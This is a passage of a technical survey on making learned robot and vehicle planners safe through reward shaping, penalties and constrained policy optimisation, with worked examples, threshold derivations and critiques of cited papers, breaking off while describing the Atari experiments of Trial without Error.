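# Training safety into learned planners: reward shaping, Bayesian and robust regression, and constrained policy optimisation

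## Learned planners and what it means to guarantee their safety

A learned planner is a neural network or other fitted model that chooses the actions of a robot, a vehicle or a software agent. It takes in what the system observes, such as camera images, joint angles or a position on a map, and outputs either the next action or a short trajectory to follow. Engineers fit the planner's parameters to data instead of writing its rules by hand, which helps where nobody knows how to write the rules. However, nobody can tell just by inspecting the trained network what it will do in a situation that the data did not cover.

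Three families of training methods are meant to make a learned planner safe before it is used. Reward shaping and penalties change the number that the planner learns to maximise. Bayesian and robust regression estimate an unknown part of the world, such as how a drone responds to wind, and bound the error of that estimate. Constrained policy optimisation searches for the best behaviour under a limit on expected harm. The word "safe" covers several claims of very different strength, so we need to be careful in stating what each family establishes.

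### How a planner learns

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of learning from rewards. At each time step the system is in a *state* $s$, which includes everything that affects what happens next. For a car, this means the position, speed and heading of the car itself and of the cars around it. The planner picks an *action* $a$, such as a steering angle. The world then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$, and the planner receives a *reward* $r(s,a)$, a number that scores the step. Researchers call this set-up a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the planner chooses an action in each state, and it may be random. A *run* is the sequence of states and actions from a start to an end.

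The *return* of a run is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t), \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1.$$

Here $H$ is the last step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Since both the world and the policy can be random, the usual aim is to maximise the *expected* return. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define this as the average return over the starting states and everything that can follow from them. A policy that achieves the maximum is called optimal.

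The state in this sense is an idealisation. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*, a survey of learned robots, that a camera image can show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain. Much of the theory avoids this problem by assuming that the planner has access to the full state.

There are two main ways to train the policy. In *imitation learning*, which uses no reward, engineers record the states an expert met and the actions the expert took, then fit the network so that its actions differ as little as possible, on average, from the expert's. The expert may be a human driver or a planning program too slow to run on the vehicle. In *reinforcement learning*, the planner acts, collects rewards and shifts its policy towards actions that led to higher returns. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) divides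 reinforcement learning by whether the learner builds a model of its environment. A model-based learner plans with its model, which is quick in small problems but impractical in large ones. A model-free learner works by trial and error. It scales much better, but it needs many samples and has to try a good deal of unsafe behaviour to learn that the behaviour is unsafe. Any claim of safety therefore needs to specify when it applies, because some algorithms aim to keep the system safe throughout training and others only once training has converged.

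### A fast road and a slow road

Suppose a vehicle repeatedly makes the same delivery and can take either of two roads. A trip on the fast road earns a reward of 10 and ends in a collision 1 time in 1,000. A trip on the slow road earns 8 and never ends in a collision. Each trip is one run, with a single action (the choice of road) and a single reward, so discounting has no effect. The reward does not yet account for collisions, so a trip on the fast road earns 10 even if the vehicle crashes.

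A policy here is a probability $q$ of taking the fast road. Its expected return is $8 + 2q$ and its collision probability is $q/1000$. The return is highest at $q = 1$, so a reinforcement-learning algorithm that works perfectly will send the vehicle down the fast road on every trip. An imitation learner would take whichever road its demonstrator took.

### Safety and liveness

In computer science, "safety" has a narrow meaning that Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, trace to a 1977 paper by Leslie Lamport. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, and a liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider made both definitions exact by treating a property as a set of infinite runs. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has an identifiable point, such as a collision, after which no continuation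 could satisfy the property. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a run has some continuation that satisfies it, as when a car that has not yet arrived may still arrive. They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

For a vehicle with obstacles to avoid and a goal to reach, Sun and Shoukry (2021), in *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, write the two requirements as follows. Let $\xi_{x_0}(t)$ be the state at step $t$ when the vehicle starts at $x_0$ and follows the planner, let $O_1, \dots, O_m$ be the obstacles, and let $T$ be a time limit. Then

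$$\text{safety:}\quad \xi_{x_0}(t) \notin O_i \ \text{ for every step } t \text{ and every obstacle } i,$$

$$\text{liveness:}\quad \xi_{x_0}(t') \in \text{goal} \ \text{ for some step } t' \text{ between } 1 \text{ and } T.$$

The planner satisfies a requirement only if the requirement holds for every $x_0$ in a stated set of starting states. By the older definition, the second line is a safety property rather than a liveness property, because nothing can repair a run that has not arrived within $T$ steps. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) classifies deadlines in general as safety properties, since a requirement to deliver a result within two seconds is violated once two seconds pass without one. It also observes that code that does nothing satisfies every safety specification. A parked car, for example, avoids every fixed obstacle, so a safety property always comes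 with a goal or a reward.

A safety property concerns whole runs, so checking each state separately is not enough to establish it. A car two metres from a wall at 50 kilometres an hour has not yet collided with anything, but no action can prevent the collision. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) therefore treat an action as verified safe only if every state it can lead to is safe and offers another verified action, and so on to the end of the run. They also point out that engineers often weaken the property before proving anything. Under "legal" or "passive" safety, a collision does not count as a violation if another road user causes it and the vehicle cannot avoid it, so a planner proven legally safe can still crash.

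The set of starting states matters just as much. Sun and Shoukry used ordinary imitation learning to train planners for a simulated wheeled robot, with an expert program that solves an optimisation problem at each step. They trained three networks, with two hidden layers of 10 neurons, two of 64 and three of 128, until each had a low error against the expert. For each network, they could still find starting states from which the robot took an unsafe path. The training error is an average over the expert's data, so a network can have a low error while steering badly in a few states next to an obstacle, where bad steering does harm.

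### Four kinds of claim

Write $N$ for the number of unsafe steps in a run. Most statements that a planner is "safe" then come down to one of these:

- safe in every run: $N = 0$ in every run from the stated starting states;
- safe with at least a stated probability: $\Pr(N = 0) \ge 1 - \delta$;
- harm below a limit on average: $\mathbb{E}[N] \le d$, or the same with some other measure of cost in place of $N$;
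- no harm in tests: $N = 0$ in each of $n$ runs that somebody tried.

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) ranks the first three as levels of safety. The lowest level includes limits on average cost and penalties that only encourage the system to respect a constraint. Test results fall outside this ranking because they are evidence about a planner, though people often offer them in place of a guarantee.

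The two roads show how far the claims can come apart. Count a collision as one unsafe step.

| Claim | Fast road | Slow road |
|---|---|---|
| No trip ever ends in a collision | False | True |
| A trip is free of collisions with probability at least 99% | True (99.9%) | True |
| Collisions average less than 0.01 a trip | True (0.001) | True |
| 50 test trips pass without a collision | True with probability 95% | True |

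Only the claim about every trip reliably distinguishes the roads. Tightening the thresholds to 1 in 10,000 would make the claims about the probability and the average distinguish them too, so either kind of claim means little unless the reader knows its threshold.

A probabilistic guarantee also has to specify which event the probability refers to. Brunke and colleagues apply theirs to each constraint at each time step, whereas *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the stronger requirement that the system stay in its safe set over the entire run with probability at least $1 - \delta$. A planner that is safe at each step with probability 99.99% may have only a 90% chance of staying safe throughout a run of 1,000 steps. Risk accumulates across runs in the same way. If trips are independent, a vehicle that takes the fast road 1,000 times has a 63% chance of at least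 one collision.

A limit on the average is looser in a different way, since it does not fix how the harm falls across runs. Suppose the unsafe event is driving too close to a cyclist, which can go on for many steps. An average of one unsafe step a run is compatible with one such step in every run, and equally with 99 clean runs and then one that contains 100 unsafe steps. There is nevertheless a bridge from averages to probabilities. Wachi and colleagues give the inequality

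$$\Pr(N \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}[N],$$

which holds because the chance that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their separate chances. If somebody could establish that a planner averages at most 0.01 unsafe steps a run, it would follow that at most 1 run in 100 contains any. The bridge has limits. It tells one nothing when the average is 1 or more, and it needs an undiscounted count. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at step 200 adds only 0.13 to a discounted total, so a small discounted cost can go with frequent late collisions.

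Requiring a limit to hold with certainty, and not just on average, can change the kind of policy needed. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) considers a cap on the damage in a run that must hold with probability one, which for practical purposes means in every run. A policy that depends only on the current state is not adequate for this problem. The planner must also track the damage so far, because an action that is acceptable with most of the allowance left may be unacceptable with none.

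Könighofer and colleagues repeat an old warning from software engineering that testing can reveal failures but cannot show that there are none. Gao and colleagues give the standard 95% confidence bound. After $n$ independent runs with no failure, the failure rate could still be as high as $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$. That is 13.9% after 20 clean runs and 5.8% after 50. To show by testing alone that a road has at most 1 collision per 1,000 trips takes about 3,000 trips without one. Even then, the bound applies only to conditions like those of the test, so it would not cover icy roads if the test trips included none.

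In proofs, a *safety guarantee* is a conclusion, derived from stated assumptions, that the planner in use keeps a safety property, either always or with at least a stated probability. A limit on average harm qualifies only if it is proven and then converted into such a conclusion by the step described above. A test record without failures qualifies only as a statistical statement about more runs of the same kind. Brunke and colleagues add that a guarantee can come only from the assumptions and structure in the formal problem statement. If the assumed road friction is wrong, the car may slide even if the proof is valid.

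### Training, verification and intervention

Sun and Shoukry sort the literature on safe learned controllers (their term for planners of this kind) by when engineers address safety. Engineers can build safety into the training, verify the finished network, or have a separate mechanism check and override the network's proposed actions while the system runs. Verification means checking mathematically that the network satisfies a property for every input in a stated set. In their view, verification assesses a given planner but does not help to design a safe one, while run-time methods tend to need a lot of computation, work only with particular controller structures, or depend on assumptions about the system.

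Under safety in training they name three families, with these works as examples:

- reward shaping: Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2020), *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks*, and Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018), *Trial without Error*;
- Bayesian and robust regression: Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*; Liu, Shi and colleagues (2019), *Robust Regression for Safe Exploration in Control*; and Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), *Training Robust Neural Networks Using Lipschitz Bounds*;
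- policy optimisation with constraints: Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), *Constrained Policy Optimization*; Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*; and Wen, Duan and colleagues (2020), *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization*.

The grouping is rough. *Trial without Error* is about human intervention, as its subtitle indicates, and Turchetta and colleagues' paper is grouped under policy optimisation although it uses Gaussian processes, a Bayesian regression method. Sun and Shoukry write of all three families that "these approaches do not provide provable guarantees on the safety of the trained controller." They use this claim to motivate their own method, which restricts the network's weights during training, and do not argue the claim separately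 for each work.

Other surveys broadly support the sentence, with at least one complication. Krasowski and colleagues agree that most safe reinforcement learning comes without a guarantee, but they place Turchetta and colleagues' paper among the methods with probabilistic guarantees. Wachi and colleagues list its algorithm as safe both during training and after convergence. These classifications are consistent with the sentence if "provable guarantees" means safety in every run. If the sentence is also meant to rule out guarantees that hold with a stated probability, it needs an argument against the assumptions behind each method, and those assumptions differ considerably between families of methods.

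## Reward shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping, an idea from behavioural psychology, adds terms to the reward to steer learning, usually because the original reward is too rare for the planner to learn much from. A careless addition can change which policy is best. Shaping based on a potential function provably avoids this, but this guarantee also limits what it can do for safety.

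### A bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a learner to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The learner rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near its starting point, because it collected reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

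Klassen (2016) illustrates the problem with a small numerical example in the seminar slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The bicycle has four positions, and reaching the goal from the last one earns a reward of 100. Every other move earns −1, and there is no discounting. If a designer adds 3 to the reward for every move towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back still earns −1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. If it repeats this for long enough, it earns more than it would by reaching the goal.

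The fix is to also subtract 3 for every move away from the goal. Going forward and back then gives a total reward of −2, the same as without shaping.

### Why the added terms cancel

The repaired bonus is an instance of potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ the term

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

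In Klassen's example the potentials of the four positions are 0, 3, 6 and 9. Now add up the discounted shaping terms along a run:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^{H+1}\Phi(s_{H+1}) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Each intermediate state contributes a positive term on arrival and an equal negative term on departure. These cancel, leaving only the terms for the first and last states. If every state in which a run can end has potential zero, the first term on the right is zero. If runs never end, it tends to zero, provided that $\Phi$ is bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1. In both cases the shaped return is $G - \Phi(s_0)$. Since the starting state does not depend on the policy, every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies does not change.

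Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved this result and also a converse. Apart from rescaling the reward by a positive factor, any other kind of addition can make a suboptimal policy look best unless one assumes more about the decision process. People sometimes take the converse to mean that all useful shaping must have this form. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the weaker and correct reading, which is that no other form is safe for every possible set of transition probabilities. ("Safe" here means only that the optimal policies stay the same.)

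Since shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, its benefit must be faster learning. Bahrpeyma describes a result by Wiewiora (2003) that explains how this works for learners that keep a table of action values. A learner that receives the shaping terms and starts with all its values at zero makes the same updates as an unshaped learner that starts with the values $\Phi(s)$. The potential is therefore a first guess at how good each state is, which experience then corrects. Klassen points out that the ideal guess would be the true optimal value of each state. The gain in practice varies. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of simulated humanoid robots, found only a marginal improvement in learning speed, although the shaped rewards were easier to scale.

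### What a potential can do about danger

In the earlier example of the fast and slow roads, each trip can be split into two steps. The vehicle first chooses a road and collects its reward of 10 or 8, then drives to the end. Suppose a cautious designer gives the fast road a potential of −5 and the slow road +5, with zero at the depot and at the end of every trip. Choosing the fast road then adds a shaping term of $-5\gamma$, and reaching its end adds +5 one step later, which is discounted to $+5\gamma$. These terms cancel, as do those for the slow road, so the roads are still worth 10 and 8. Changing the roads' potentials would not affect these values, and a nonzero potential at the depot would shift both equally.

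The cancellation causes a problem near obstacles. If every state within a metre of a wall has potential −100, entering that zone adds a penalty of about 100. Driving away cancels the penalty, but so does hitting the wall, because the collision ends the run at potential zero.

The designer could instead give the collision itself a potential of −5,000 and leave it there when the run ends. A trip on the fast road would then lose about 5 on average, and the slow road would become the better choice. But the term left over at the end of a run would depend on what the planner did, so the invariance proof would no longer apply. The theorem's assumptions, as Bahrpeyma lists them, include a condition on final states that rules this out. In effect, the designer would have added a penalty for collisions, which would work only because it changes the optimal policy.

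### From a formula to a potential

*Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks* (Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2020) is one of the two works that Sun and Shoukry cite for safety through reward shaping. Its potentials come from a formula in temporal logic, a formal notation for claims about what happens over time. The running example is a cleaning robot that earns reward for finding trash. Trash tends to appear where people are, so the designer supplies the formula $\square\,\textit{human\_visible}$, "a human is always visible".

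1. *Translate the formula into an automaton.* The automaton is a small machine with finitely many states that reads, at each step, whether the human is visible. It stays in an accepting state as long as nothing has broken the formula. This works only for formulas that express safety properties in the sense of Alpern and Schneider.
2. *Combine the automaton with the decision process.* Each state of the product is a pair $(s,q)$ of a world state and an automaton state. The transition probabilities are those of the world, and $q$ records whether the run has already violated the formula.
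3. *Find the winning region* $W$. This is the set of state-action pairs from which the robot can keep the probability of ever violating the formula at zero. A graph search over the product finds it. A robot that can see the human at this moment may still be outside $W$, because the human might step into a side room where the robot cannot keep them in view.
4. *Assign the potentials.* Every pair in $W$ gets the same constant $C$, and every other pair gets some smaller number:

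$$\Phi(s,a) = \begin{cases} C & \text{if } (s,a) \in W,\\ d(s,a) < C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the cleaning example $C = 1$, and $d$ is minus the distance from the robot's state to the nearest state in $W$.

The third step looks ahead in the same way as Krasowski and colleagues' definition of a verified action. If the model of the world is correct, $W$ holds exactly the information needed to keep the robot from ever violating the formula, but the fourth step uses that information only as a suggestion.

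### Recovering the original policy

A cleaning robot's job has no natural end, so Jiang and colleagues maximise the long-run average reward per step, written $\rho$, instead of a discounted return. They build on R-learning, an algorithm that estimates for each state and action a value $Q(s,a)$: the total by which future rewards exceed the average if the planner takes $a$ in $s$ and then follows its policy. With no discounting, the shaping term is

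$$F(s,a,s') = \Phi(s', a^*) - \Phi(s,a),$$

where $a^*$ is the best action in $s'$ under the original reward. Along a run of the optimal policy these terms telescope as before. What remains after $n$ steps is a bounded number, and dividing it by $n$ makes it vanish, so the optimal policy's average reward does not change.

There is a complication, because this potential depends on the action as well as the state. Jiang and colleagues show that the learner's target is

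$$\hat Q(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s,a),$$

where $Q^*$ holds the optimal values under the original reward. Subtracting different amounts from different actions can reverse their order. Suppose that in some state the advised action has $Q^* = 10$ and $\Phi = 1$, while the other has $Q^* = 9$ and $\Phi = -6$. Then $\hat Q$ is 9 for the first and 15 for the second, and a planner that simply took the highest $\hat Q$ would choose wrongly. The remedy is to add the potential back when choosing:

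$$\pi^*(s) = \arg\max_a \big(\hat Q(s,a) + \Phi(s,a)\big).$$

Under this rule, if $\hat Q$ starts at zero everywhere, the planner at first ranks actions by $\Phi$ alone and so follows the formula wherever it can. As the estimates of $\hat Q$ improve, the sum approaches $Q^*$ and the formula stops affecting which action the planner chooses.

The theorem concerns the exact solution, but in practice nobody knows $a^*$ in advance, so the algorithm uses its current best guess. Jiang and colleagues also describe $\hat Q$ as the unique solution of its equation, which is slightly too strong because adding the same constant to every entry gives another solution. This does not affect the choice of action.

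### Good advice and bad advice

The experiments compare shaping with plain R-learning and with shielding, which blocks actions that could violate the formula. The main tasks are sweeping a simulated building and a version of cart-pole, a standard control problem in which a cart on a track must balance a pole. The cart earns reward while it stays within 2.4 units of the centre and the pole stays within 12 degrees of upright. Jiang and colleagues tried two formulas for each task, one that fits the reward and one that does not. The sweeping results are averages over 100 runs.

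| Formula | When the advice is correct | When the advice is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| Sweeping: always stay in the kitchen | Shielding does well at once and shaping soon catches up; both learn much faster than R-learning | The corridor also needs cleaning; shielding never discovers this, and shaping learns to sweep there too |
| Sweeping: always keep the human visible | Shielding does best; shaping and R-learning stay below the optimum | Staying in the corridor pays better than following the human; shielding keeps following, while shaping adapts and starts ahead of R-learning |
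| Cart-pole: keep the cart in range | Shaping and shielding both do far better than R-learning, which mostly fails to stay in range | With a stated range of 2 units instead of 2.4, shielding restricts the cart too much and earns less than shaping |

The learner in the cart-pole task had no full model of the dynamics, so Jiang and colleagues approximated the winning region by predicting the cart's next position from its current speed. A smaller test in a 6-by-6 grid showed the same pattern. The advice there was to move only down or right, which became wrong when the experimenters added a wall. The potential built from logic did about as well as one Ng and colleagues had designed by hand for a similar grid.

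These results are fairly convincing evidence about learning speed, but they suggest that shielding is safer than shaping. They all measure average reward, and shielding "fails" in the right-hand column because it keeps to the formula. Suppose the formula were "never enter the loading bay", where forklifts operate, and the bay contained plenty of trash. The shielded robot would leave the trash alone, while the shaped robot would eventually learn to go in and collect it.

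In the second row, where the human was the only source of trash, following the formula was the best policy, yet the shaped learner still lost sight of the human. It chose actions partly at random throughout training to explore, and nothing stopped it from choosing a bad one. A reward that favours following the formula therefore does not prevent violations during training.

### Is this a safety method?

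Jiang and colleagues wanted an agent to learn the original task faster without losing the optimal policy, even when that policy violates their formula. They write that the actions the formula discourages are "not inherently unsafe" but only not recommended, and they contrast their approach with work that uses formulas as safety constraints.

Potential-based shaping can therefore help a planner become safe only if the original reward already favours safe behaviour. The planner may then reach a good policy in fewer trials, which matters if each failed trial damages a robot. However, the theorem does not establish how close to optimal a neural network will be when training stops. Sun and Shoukry are right that the method gives no provable guarantee of safety, but this is weak evidence against reward shaping as a route to safety, because the method they cite was designed to leave the best policy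 unchanged.

Logically-constrained reinforcement learning, as Könighofer and colleagues call it, is a better test case. It also turns a formula into an automaton, but then uses the automaton to determine the reward, so the optimal policy is the one most likely to satisfy the formula. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that this minimises the risk of a violation after training, and that safety during training needs a separate restriction on exploration. The minimised risk can still be high, because in some environments even the best policy fails often.

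### Recent work on logic and learned potentials

Recent logic-based research still uses logical formulas to define the reward. *Do It for HER* (2026) specifies rewards in a first-order temporal logic, which can describe objects and their relations. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) combines a logic for continuous signals with reward machines, automata that encode a reward function.

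Other researchers let the potential change during training. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the invariance proof still holds if the shaping term uses the old potential for the state the planner leaves and the new one for the state it enters, $\gamma\,\Phi_{k+1}(s') - \Phi_k(s)$. This is easy to implement incorrectly because many algorithms store past transitions and reuse them later. If a programmer updates only one of the two potentials in a stored transition, the terms no longer cancel. Bahrpeyma also recounts an error in the theory. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to turn arbitrary advice into a changing potential and claimed that it preserved the optimal policy. Behboudian and colleagues later showed that it can alter the optimal policy, and that correcting the error removed much of the method's benefit in their tests.

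The newest source of potentials is a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together. Bahrpeyma describes a 2026 preprint in which Müller and Kudenko learn a potential with guidance from such a model. They claim that their method leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but Bahrpeyma has not independently verified this. A vision-language model might well recognise a stairwell or a forklift as dangerous, but if the claim holds, this can affect only how quickly the planner learns. If the original reward favours driving through the stairwell, doing so would still be optimal.

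## Penalties for unsafe behaviour

A penalty is a negative reward for an unsafe state or action. Unlike potential-based shaping, it is meant to change which policy is optimal, so its size matters. In some problems, a short calculation gives a finite penalty above which every optimal policy is safe. In experiments, however, trained networks have kept violating constraints under large penalties.

### The price of a collision

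In the earlier example, the fast road earns 10 a trip and ends in a collision 1 time in 1,000, while the slow road earns 8 and never ends in one. If the designer subtracts a penalty $P$ for each collision, a trip on the fast road is worth $10 - P/1000$ on average, so the planner switches to the slow road only when $P$ exceeds 2,000. With a penalty of 1,000, which is 100 times the reward for a trip on the fast road, a perfect learner would still take the fast road every time.

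In general, the threshold is the extra reward from the risky option divided by its collision probability. If the fast road's collision probability were 1 in 1,000,000, the penalty would have to exceed 2,000,000. No finite penalty $P$ rules out every risk, because the planner will still choose the fast road for 2 extra units of reward if the collision probability is below $2/P$.

A penalty cannot express every preference about risk. If the planner takes the fast road with probability $q$, its expected return is $8 + q(2 - P/1000)$, which is highest at $q = 1$ when $P$ is below 2,000 and at $q = 0$ when it is above. Suppose the operator will tolerate one collision in 2,000 trips. The best policy within that limit takes the fast road half the time and has an expected return of 9 per trip before penalties, but no value of $P$ makes it the only optimal policy. When $P$ is exactly 2,000, every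 value of $q$ is equally good, including $q = 1$, which breaks the limit. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) use a similar example in *Safe Value Functions* to argue that penalties alone are a poor fit for problems that allow some risk.

If every useful option is risky, a very large penalty can stop the planner from doing anything useful. Suppose the slow road now has a collision probability of 1 in 10,000 and the vehicle can stay at the depot for a reward of 0. The planner takes the slow road for penalties between about 2,200 and 80,000, and stays at the depot for penalties above 80,000.

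### When a finite penalty is enough

The original example has a finite threshold because the slow road never leads to a collision. A more general threshold follows from four assumptions:

- the dynamics are deterministic, so that an action taken in a given state always has the same result;
- from the starting state, some policy avoids a violation forever;
- the reward at each step, before any penalty, lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$;
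- at most $H$ steps separate the last state in which the planner could still have avoided a violation from the violation itself.

The planner pays $P$ once, at the violation. Take any policy that ends in a violation and consider the last state in which it could still have avoided one. From there, a safe continuation earns at least $r_{\min}$ at every step, for a discounted total of at least

$$\frac{r_{\min}}{1-\gamma}.$$

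The unsafe continuation earns at most $r_{\max}$ at every step, even if rewards continue after the violation. Discounting shrinks the penalty by a factor of $\gamma^H$ at most, so the total is no more than

$$\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma} - \gamma^H P.$$

The safe continuation is therefore better whenever

$$P > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^H}.$$

Above this threshold, every optimal policy is safe, because any policy that leads to a violation would earn more reward by switching to the safe continuation in time.

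With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 10$, the threshold is about 111. The most the planner could gain from unsafe behaviour over the rest of the run is 100, and the remaining 11 offsets the discounting of the penalty. For vehicles, $H$ often has a natural value because, as Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, a car never has to look further ahead than the time it needs to stop. If stopping takes two seconds and the planner acts ten times a second, $H$ is about 20 and the threshold rises only to 122.

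The discount factor affects the threshold in two opposing ways, as these values for rewards between 0 and 1 show:

| Discount factor | Threshold for $H = 10$ | Threshold for $H = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 29 | 376,000 |
| 0.99 | 111 | 273 |
| 0.999 | 1,010 | 1,105 |

A low discount factor reduces the future reward at stake, but it also shrinks distant penalties to almost nothing. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the penalty for a crash 100 steps away is discounted to less than 0.003% of its full value.

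### Published theorems and their assumptions

Thomas and colleagues prove nearly the same result in a different form. In their version, an unsafe state is absorbing, which means that the system stays there forever, and the planner receives $-C$ at every step. They show that every safe action has a higher optimal value than every unsafe one if

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max},$$

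where $H^*$ plays the role of $H$. In the example above, $C$ only needs to exceed 0.106. This looks far smaller than 111, but the planner pays it at every later step and also forgoes a reward of up to 1 each time. The discounted total is $(0.106 + 1)/0.01$, or about 111 again. There is a small slip in their counting. Their assumption measures $H^*$ from the first state in which a violation is already unavoidable, while their proof measures it from the state before. Correcting this raises the required $C$ to 0.117.

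The proof also assumes that the planner knows the dynamics. To relax this assumption, Thomas and colleagues consider a learned model that predicts a set of possible next states, and assume the set always contains the true one. The planner then values each action by the worst state in its set. This policy acts safely in any state where at least one action has a pessimistic value of $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ or more. Far from the training data, the sets may have to be so large that no action reaches this value, in which case the theorem does not guarantee safety.

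Their practical algorithm trains several neural networks to predict the next state and simulates 10 steps ahead. Unlike the theorem, it averages over the networks' predictions instead of taking the worst, because using the worst case discouraged exploration too much. On four simulated robots, it achieved returns similar to or better than those of several model-free safe-learning methods, with a fraction of the violations. The results support combining penalties with prediction to reduce harm during learning, though some violations still occurred. They do not show that the theorem's guarantee applies to the networks.

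Massiani and colleagues prove a stronger result about optimal policies. They define the *viability kernel* as the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. If the time to failure outside this set has an upper bound, there is a finite penalty above which all optimal policies are safe from every state in the kernel. These policies also earn as much reward as any safe policy could, and in theory raising the penalty further does no harm. Like Thomas and colleagues, they assume deterministic dynamics and bounded rewards.

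Their main theorem also assumes that failure ends the run, which can greatly reduce the threshold. With the same rewards, discount factor and $H$ as before, their formula gives about 11.6 instead of 111, because a planner that crashes loses 100 units of later reward. This reduction requires positive rewards. If each step's reward is between −1 and 0 instead, a crash also ends the negative rewards, and the threshold is again about 111.

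Massiani and colleagues show that the penalty needed also depends on other details of the reward, using a simplified satellite problem with $\gamma = 0.6$. The satellite fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. If it earns a reward only for being at rest in the target orbit, any positive penalty is enough. If it earns the reward near the target position at any speed, the penalty must be 111 (coincidentally the same as the earlier figure), because the satellite can collect reward while moving too fast to avoid failure. If the reward is instead reduced for high speed and fuel use, the penalty must be 136. They also recommend applying the penalty at the earliest sign of unavoidable failure, because a later penalty has to be larger. For example, a robot on a shelf would be penalised when it rolls off the edge rather than when it hits the floor.

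The bound on the time to failure is restrictive. In many smooth models of physical systems, a state just outside the viability kernel can take arbitrarily long to fail, like a pencil balanced almost perfectly on its point. No finite $H$ then exists, and the argument no longer holds. Massiani and colleagues reply that such slow failures are often artefacts of the model and do not match what people observe. This is reasonable for a falling robot, but it has to be justified separately for each system.

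There is a way to avoid choosing $H$ if the world has a finite number $n$ of states. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a deterministic run under a fixed policy starts to repeat itself once it returns to an earlier state. If it ever becomes unsafe, it must do so within $n$ steps. For non-negative rewards they therefore use the penalty

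$$\frac{r_{\max}}{\gamma^n(1-\gamma)},$$

which is the threshold derived above with $r_{\min} = 0$ and $n$ in place of $H$. The method also provides a test, because the best achievable return is non-negative exactly when a safe policy exists. However, the penalty becomes enormous in large problems. With 1,000 states and $\gamma = 0.99$, it is about 2.3 million.

Miller and colleagues extend the result to random transitions by also dividing by the smallest probability of any path of $n$ steps. This generalises the fast-road example, where a rarer collision required a larger penalty. If the rarest outcome of a step has a probability of 1%, a path of 10 steps can have a probability of $10^{-20}$, so the worst-case penalty is $10^{20}$ times larger. A finite threshold still exists if some policy has no risk, but it is too large to be useful in practice.

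For their experiments, Miller and colleagues replaced $n$ with the maximum run length of 150 or 400 steps. With their discount factor of 0.995 and a reward of 1 per step, this gives penalties of roughly 424 and 1,485. They trained networks to switch simulated vehicles and aircraft between an experimental controller and a cautious backup. The chosen networks caused no violations in the tests, even from starting conditions not used in training. But a sufficient penalty did not make every trained network safe. One scenario needed a network with twice as many units per layer before training produced a safe policy, and in each scenario the researchers selected the final network from those that had already tested safe.

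The proof by Massiani and colleagues treats the value of each state separately, but a neural network uses the same weights for all states, so lowering its estimate for a dangerous state can also change its estimates for safe ones. They leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety for such a network.

### A penalty that a network kept forgetting

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, put a large penalty to the test. Their main method is human intervention, and reward shaping with a penalty is the baseline that it is meant to beat. The researchers chose three Atari games and declared one outcome in each to be a catastrophe:

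- in Pong, moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen;
- in Space Invaders, shooting the player's own defensive barriers;
- in Road Runner, losing a life on the first level.

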